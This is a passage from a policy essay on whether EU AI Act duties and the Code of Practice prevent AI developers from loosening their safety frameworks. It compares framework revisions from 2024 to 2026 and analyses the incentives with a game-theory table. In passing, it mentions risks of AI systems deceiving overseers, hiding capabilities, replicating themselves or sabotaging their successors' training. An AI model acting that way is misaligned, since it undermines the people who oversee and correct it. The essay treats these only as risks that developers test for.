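# Whether binding EU rules stop AI developers from weakening their safety frameworks

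## Voluntary safety frameworks, the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

A voluntary safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer chooses to set out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will adopt if it finds them. The developer publishes the policy and can revise it. The European Union's AI Act has since put legal duties on the companies behind the most capable models, and its accompanying code of practice asks them to keep a safety framework too. The EU version closely resembles the voluntary one, except that it goes to a regulator that can impose fines.

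### How a voluntary framework works

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It wanted to offer an example that other companies could draw on. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and more developers followed.

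These policies are built from if-then commitments, which require stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. In Anthropic's policy of October 2024, for example, one capability threshold was the ability to give serious help to someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it required a higher grade of protection, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). ASL-3 consisted of a security standard, meant to keep outsiders from stealing the model, and a deployment standard, meant to keep users from misusing it. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic planned several layers of defence: checks on who gets access, classifiers (models that screen prompts and answers as they pass), slower monitoring of the traffic afterwards, and a procedure for quickly patching new ways around the filters.

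A promise of this form requires little of a developer while its models are nowhere near the threshold. The burden comes only when a model reaches it, possibly when competitors are close behind. Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold also takes judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to document the risk that its models pursue harmful goals of their own, and how it had reduced that risk. Anthropic conceded that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that the threshold had been crossed, and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

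Anthropic also assesses its own compliance with the policy. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It disclosed these lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk. The policy gave regulators no say in that judgement or in any of the eight versions Anthropic issued between September 2023 and May 2026.

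### The AI Act and models with systemic risk

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as banned practices and high-risk systems. A separate chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under the Act, a company that places such a model on the EU market is a provider, wherever it is headquartered.

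The heaviest duties in that chapter fall on providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, and it can change the compute threshold as the technology moves.

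Nobody has set how many companies this should cover. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part of the Code, opens with a statement from the drafters, who had assumed 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties limited to the frontier.

Those duties are fairly short. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

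- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The requirement to have a written safety framework comes from the Code, not from the four duties. Providers may rely on the Code to show that they meet those duties, but its legal force is a separate question.

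The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises all of this. In July 2026 it had 145 staff across six teams, including 38 in its AI safety team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the framework requirement, concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

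The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code, 13 of them according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Nine were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, as listed in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung and Alexander Zacherl. Over nine months they produced several drafts, on which AI companies, civil society groups and other experts commented. In their closing statement they called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

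Signatories must produce two documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, covers the company's risk management as a whole. It describes how the signatory assesses and reduces systemic risk, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, who inside the company is responsible, and how it will update the document. It also defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk expressed in terms of model capabilities, and describes the safeguards the signatory would need at each tier, which makes this a form of if-then commitment. The signatory must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, normally deals with a single model. It explains why the signatory considers the model's risks acceptable, and sets out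 the test results and safeguards that support this view. The AI Office should ordinarily have the report by the time the model reaches the market. Signatories need only publish summaries of the two documents, and only as necessary.

The Code can also change. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office has committed to reviewing it at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated text.

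### Who has signed

Signing is voluntary. A provider can join at any time and, according to the same FAQ, withdraw at any time. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show by other adequate means that they do, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code.

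In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. They include most of the large Western developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 15 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. In addition, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and will have to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

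Fewer than 21 companies probably owe the AI Office a safety framework under the Code. The Safety and Security chapter is optional for a provider that has no model with systemic risk and does not intend to develop one, and the Commission's list does not show which of the smaller firms committed to it.

Meta is the most prominent developer not to have signed the code. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign. He complained of legal uncertainties for developers and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta had still not signed a year later, Soares reported on 30 July 2026. It did join a different EU code that month, which covers AI-generated content, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba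 are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can start to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For a year, providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office to reach the required standard. The Commission also promised to treat signatories that could not implement every commitment immediately as acting in good faith.

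The European Commission confirmed in August 2026 that the AI Office could now enforce the rules for general-purpose models (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

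The 2027 deadline in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* gives extra time for older models. It applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's drafters named as typical of the most advanced class, because all three came out before August 2025. The extra year matters less for safety frameworks. A framework covers how a company manages risk across its models, and a signatory that has put a new model with systemic risk on the EU market since August 2025 should already have one.

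Most of the leading Western developers have therefore agreed to keep a safety framework that the AI Office can read in full, but they still write the frameworks themselves. Several of them have meanwhile loosened the policies they published voluntarily. Does EU law stop a developer from loosening its framework?

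## What counts as weakening, and what developers changed from 2024 to 2026

Whether EU law stops a developer from weakening its framework depends partly on what counts as weakening. The simplest test is to compare the old text with the new one. A change weakens a framework if it lets the developer do something the earlier version forbade, or skip something it required.

The test applies regardless of motive. A company that drops a requirement because it proved useless has still weakened its framework, though it may have been right to do so. The test is also applied to each provision separately. Most of the larger revisions since 2024 weakened some provisions and strengthened others, and close readers of the same revision have disagreed about whether it was an improvement.

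Weakening can take at least six forms:

- dropping a commitment, such as a promise to stop training under stated conditions;
- raising a threshold, so that a model must be more capable before the safeguards fall due;
- removing a risk category, so that the framework no longer obliges the company to test for it;
- narrowing a safeguard, so that it covers fewer attackers, models or situations;
- making a promise depend on competitors, so that it can lapse if they do not match it;
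- turning a promise into a goal, which the company can miss without breaking its word.

The forms of weakening overlap. For example, raising a threshold just as a model approaches it can have the same effect as dropping the commitment, although the same change has no effect while every model is far below the threshold.

### Text, practice and publicity

A developer can weaken the text of its safety framework without weakening its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. It left the protections around its existing models in place, but promised the public less about what it would do once its models became more capable.

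A developer can also fall short of its framework without changing the text. In its first-year review, Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin in scale that its policy called for between the model being tested and a dangerous one. It then removed the figure from the policy because it did not think anyone could yet predict such margins with confidence.

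A company can also choose how much to publicize a change. It can explain the change in a blog post, list it in a changelog at the back of the document, or leave readers to find it by comparing versions. Publicity matters more for a voluntary framework than for a law because no regulator enforces the text. Criticism is one of the few consequences a company faces for weakening it, and critics have to notice a change before they can object.

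### Anthropic's first revisions, 2024 and 2025

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

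In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define its tests for ASL-4, the next level of danger, before it trained any ASL-3 model. It said that even if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes one narrow exception to the second promise, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe.

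#### Version 2.0

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened many of the rules around it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason for most of these changes.

In one change, Anthropic raised a threshold for ASL-3 protection. The 2023 text required this protection for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. From 2024, this level of ability was only a checkpoint that triggered more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3.

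Anthropic also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, shortly after missing the three-month deadline. It said the old schedule had led to frequent testing at the expense of quality. For the ASL-3 safeguards, it replaced lists of specific measures with a description of the result they should achieve. It stopped promising to protect models at the lower ASL-2 level against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's answers.

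In its changelog, Anthropic describes one narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard as a clarification of which attackers the standard covered. In 2023 the company aimed to make theft significantly expensive even for states. By March 2025, under version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic argued that a model at this level would not meaningfully add to what such attackers could already do.

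In exchange, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also began writing reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and gave internal critics and outside experts a larger role.

Perhaps the most important change was in a footnote, and the changelog does not mention it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the first two versions, identifies the change. Anthropic had refused to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse, but within 13 months it reserved the right to do so. If a rival without equivalent safeguards passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in pressing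 the US government to regulate.

#### Version 2.1

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped its promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below. It reasoned that capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the promise would add needless complexity. It replaced the promise with a general commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

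The changelog records that Anthropic made the old promise and later dropped it. On its web page about the policy's history, Anthropic mentions only the new commitment and calls the revision minor. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made the change more widely known in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete later added that Anthropic had discussed the change in a redline, a marked-up comparison linked from the web page. So Anthropic disclosed the change, but in a place where few people would look.

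#### Version 2.2

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed only one footnote, about insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

In March, Anthropic had promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the promise to "basic insider risk", meaning risk from employees who have no access to the systems that process model weights. The standard no longer covered employees who had such access or could request it for a limited time. Anthropic called these employees sophisticated insiders but defined them by their access rather than their skill.

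Anthropic argued that the change made little difference to the dangers the standard was meant to address. Its main worry about chemical and biological weapons was that large numbers of users might get an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters for everyone, than through theft. It also said that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, though it gave no number.

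Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. It had not established that the model needed this protection, and its announcement described the step as a precaution. Anthropic therefore strengthened the safeguards it used in the same month that it weakened the written standard. No public evidence shows that Anthropic would have failed the March version of the standard. But because it changed the standard just before it had to meet it, outsiders could no longer tell whether the original would have delayed the launch.

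### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2

OpenAI published the second version of its framework on 15 April 2025. The original tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, the danger that a model might manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. It also set five criteria that a risk must meet to be tracked under the framework: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

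The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the explanation unconvincing. He pointed out that OpenAI had not even included persuasion in its new research categories, which cover risks it studies but does not yet track. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the original framework, since similar policies at other companies left it out. Anthropic, for example, wrote in a footnote to its 2025 policy that it did not yet understand the risk well enough to make commitments about it.

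When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had until then said it would not release a model above that level. A model rated one level higher would therefore have been barred from release unless OpenAI could lower the risk. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for removing the category, and nothing shows that it expected a model to reach the higher level.

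OpenAI also changed the limit itself. It stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, and the new framework lets it release a model with a high level of dangerous capability if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the resulting risk. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new level describes what the model can do before them, so the limit didn't simply rise from medium to high. The rule is still looser, because OpenAI used to need a score of medium or below and now needs to conclude that its safeguards are good enough.

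OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews reported at the time. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI explained the clause in its announcement, whereas Anthropic had put its version in a footnote.

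Other changes received less attention. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes, which he called incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose).

The revision added some protections. OpenAI began to study whether models could replicate themselves or hide their capabilities, and promised to publish reports on its safeguards as well as on capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the whole update as sharpening the framework's focus and strengthening its requirements. Some of the experts Fortune cited welcomed the clearer risk categories. The Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of the company's approach in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document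 on its legal obligations.

### Google DeepMind's two revisions

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February and September 2025. Version 2 recommended a security level for each dangerous capability and set out an approach to models that might deceive their overseers. It also recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and warned that Google DeepMind might not adopt them unless other developers did too. A year later, Anthropic made a similar distinction between what it recommended for the industry and what it would do itself.

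Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework mostly added protections. It introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended safety reviews, which had previously covered releases to outside users, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy. It had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In the 2025 text, Anthropic wrote that if a new model required the ASL-3 security standard, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If it could find no adequate stopgap for a deployed model, it would withdraw the model or even delete its weights.

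Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no such general promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both of which concern only models able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a convincing case for their own safety. If Anthropic is not well ahead and some competitors are careless, neither situation applies.

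Anthropic turned its requirement for security against state-level attackers into a recommendation for the industry. Under its 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress had to be protected at least against theft by such attackers. In version 3.0 of the policy, this standard, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, appears only in the column for the industry. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security. It leaves the details to a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it says are "not hard commitments".

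Anthropic also raised its threshold for AI research. Two weeks after deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research, it dropped that threshold and the written account of risk that crossing it would have required. A model would cross the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. However, Anthropic had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its decision about that model. These reports partly met the obligation it dropped.

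Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy, along with references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Cyber operations had been a capability that the company was assessing, never a full category. Anthropic also added a category for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained.

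Anthropic also changed what it means by catastrophe. In 2023 it meant events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The examples in version 3.0 are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's central argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its influence over safety. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

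Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

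Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later safeguards looked unachievable for a single company. Anthropic cited RAND's view that the highest security level is "currently not possible". It could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

#### What Anthropic added

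The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and any internal models that pose significant further risks. It must assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

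Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the new threshold for AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the report that readers could not judge its conclusions. When Anthropic published the policy, its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots.

Anthropic also committed to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors did. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

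### How GovAI's researchers judged version 3.0

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe their first reaction to the new policy as "rather negative". The end of the pause commitment troubled them most. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable and defends deployment anyway. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They count 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

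They became more positive about the policy as they studied it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the promise and actually stop, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise but use the escape clause about rivals, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding; or openly drop the promise and offer something else. They preferred the last option. They valued the Risk Reports for covering internal models and for explaining decisions to proceed, which no other frontier company did in a structured way. They also thought the Roadmap set concrete near-term goals, whereas the old policy had only an undefined ASL-4.

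They had reservations because Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They say it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of the most capable models. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

Their argument is a good reason to prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody expects a company to keep, but it does not show that the text stayed as strong as before. The escape clause made the old commitment conditional, but Anthropic could invoke it only if a rival was at or near a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and it then had to acknowledge the overall risk and campaign for regulation. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic go ahead without showing any of this. Williams and Freund note that Holden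 Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied pause commitments its biggest change.

### Anthropic's later updates in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. These updates were smaller and went in both directions.

In version 3.1, of 2 April, Anthropic clarified the threshold for AI research. The original wording could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic chose the second, which is harder to reach because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the results. It also stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The changelog lists another change that the web page does not describe, to the use of internal feedback on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had assigned the feedback to separate internal reviewers, but in the July text Anthropic promises only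 to seek comprehensive feedback inside the company.

Version 3.2, dated 29 April, strengthened Anthropic's framework by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about the choice of reviewers.

In version 3.3, of 26 May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in a way that is hard to classify as weakening or strengthening. Under version 3.0, a model had to give significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts. It now has to replace the scarce expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which makes the threshold harder to reach. But the threshold now covers weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19, rather than only those that could do far more.

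In version 3.4, of 8 July, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross its AI research threshold if they made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress were declining. In that case, there would be good reason to expect the trend to continue without accelerating. By this version, a model could also cross the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

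The same update narrowed the internal audience for complete Risk Reports. Anthropic had shared them with all staff with regular clearance, but now has to share them with at least 200 employees. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. In return, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version.

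### The main changes

| Change | Form | Announced? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024): signs of self-replication no longer require ASL-3 | Raised threshold | Yes, in the changelog | Such abilities do not need ASL-3 |
| Anthropic 2.0: safeguards may fall if a rival does not match them | Dependence on competitors | In a footnote, not in the changelog | Anthropic would add little to the risk |
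| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025): no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dropped commitment | In the changelog, not in the web summary | Needless complexity |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025): security standard excludes insiders with access to weight systems | Narrowed safeguard | Yes, as a minor revision | Insider theft matters little to the main threats |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025): persuasion no longer tracked | Removed risk category | Yes | Other policies deal with it |
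| OpenAI 2: requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system | Dependence on competitors | Yes | The risk landscape would have changed |
| Google DeepMind 2 (February 2025): some safeguards may depend on other developers | Dependence on competitors | In the framework | They do less good if others do not adopt them |
| Google DeepMind 3 (September 2025): harmful manipulation added | Strengthening | Yes | Models could change beliefs and behaviour at scale |
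| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026): general pause commitment ends | Dropped commitment; dependence on competitors | Yes | A lone pause could leave the least careful in the lead |
| Anthropic 3.0: security against states becomes an industry recommendation | Promise turned into a goal | Yes | One company may be unable to achieve it alone |
| Anthropic 3.0: entry-level research threshold goes | Raised threshold | In the new text, not in the announcement | None specific to this change |
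| Anthropic 3.0: radiological and nuclear weapons go | Removed risk category | In the new text, not in the announcement | None |
| Anthropic 3.0: regular Risk Reports | Strengthening | Yes | More transparency about risks and decisions |
| Anthropic 3.2 (April 2026): trust can demand external review | Strengthening | Yes | None |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026): fewer staff see complete Risk Reports | Narrowed safeguard | Yes, in the changelog | Sensitive information in a growing company |

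## The argument that legal duties prevent weakening, premise by premise

Supporters of the AI Act argue that companies could loosen their safety policies because little besides their reputation held them to their promises, and that a legal duty changes this. Lawmakers, think tanks and safety researchers have made parts of this argument, but no single author seems to have set out the whole of it.

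Siméon Campos comes closest to making the full argument. He founded SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) complained that companies had been "cherry picking" the risks they covered, whereas the Code gives every signatory the same basic list of risks. He pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed its standard for protection against insiders just before releasing Claude Opus 4, and that the Code asks for such protection. He was also surprised that company representatives ranked the Code far above any voluntary commitment he had discussed with them.

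His colleague Henry Papadatos stressed in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the Code requires companies to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than waiting until they are about to release a model.

In March 2025 eight of the Act's negotiators protested to the Commission about a draft of the Code that made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) argued that the Act already obliged providers to deal with these risks. They worried about what would happen if a provider took up more extreme political positions or adopted policies that made its models less reliable. However, they were objecting mainly to the drafting of the Code and did not discuss companies that rewrite their own frameworks.

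The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code made a weaker claim. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the Code only one part of a wider regime, which would also need regular updates and far more staff at the AI Office.

### The five premises

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Voluntary frameworks loosen because only reputation holds companies to them, while competition pushes the other way.
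2. EU law obliges providers to have a framework.
3. The law fixes what the framework must contain, or at least the direction in which it may change.
4. The document that the law requires governs what the company actually does.
5. An outside body can notice a breach and act on it.

Premise 1 explains why anyone would want such a law. The conclusion that the law prevents weakening requires all four of the other premises to be true.

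Supporters of premise 2 stress that the Code rests on a statute. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, contrasts the Code in this respect with the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. But the framework requirement is in the Code, and Caroli and Uuk (2025), who also support the rules, write in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that the binding duties are in the Act itself, not the Code.

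For premise 3, Campos relies on the requirement that a framework be state of the art. Papadatos concedes that companies still define their own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable.

Premise 4 gets the least attention, and supporters mostly assume it. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* distinguishes its Frontier Compliance Framework, which serves legal requirements, from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which "remains our voluntary safety policy".

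Supporters treat premise 5 as something they still have to bring about. Soares reported that in July 2026 researchers and civil society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped to organise the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These inquiries give the premise only limited support, because a hacked company is easier to notice than a looser sentence in a framework.

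The next section tests premises 2 and 5. The three sections after that test premise 3, and the section on separate compliance documents tests premise 4.

### Competition as a collective-action problem

A good deal of evidence supports Premise 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some safeguards depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic cited "heightened competition" when it gave up its promise to pause, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In June 2025 a group that included the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton cited the same trend in arguing for firm EU rules, writing that the main providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", as quoted in CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*.

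Competition could have this effect even if every company would like the industry to be careful. Suppose companies A and B can each keep or loosen their safeguards. Loosening saves time and wins customers from a more careful rival, but if both do it, both face a greater risk of accidents and public backlash. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B keeps | B loosens |
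|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A loosens | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 4 by loosening its own and 3 by keeping them. If B loosens, A gets 2 by loosening and 1 by keeping. A therefore does better by loosening in both cases, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both loosen and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping their safeguards.

Now suppose that a law obliges both companies to keep their safeguards, and that breaking it costs a company 2 points.

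| | B keeps | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A loosens | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping is now the better choice for each company whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, not just the 2 used here. But a company will also consider how likely it is to be penalized. A fine worth 4 points deters a company only if it thinks the chance of paying is more than one in four, so the model works only if premise 5 holds. Papadatos doubts that the Act's fines are large enough. They depend on turnover, and many frontier companies spend far more than they earn, so they might treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

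The law must also apply to both companies. If B stays out of the EU market and loosens its safeguards, A keeps its own and gets 1 while B gets 4. This is close to the outcome Anthropic says it fears if it pauses alone.

#### Does the model fit?

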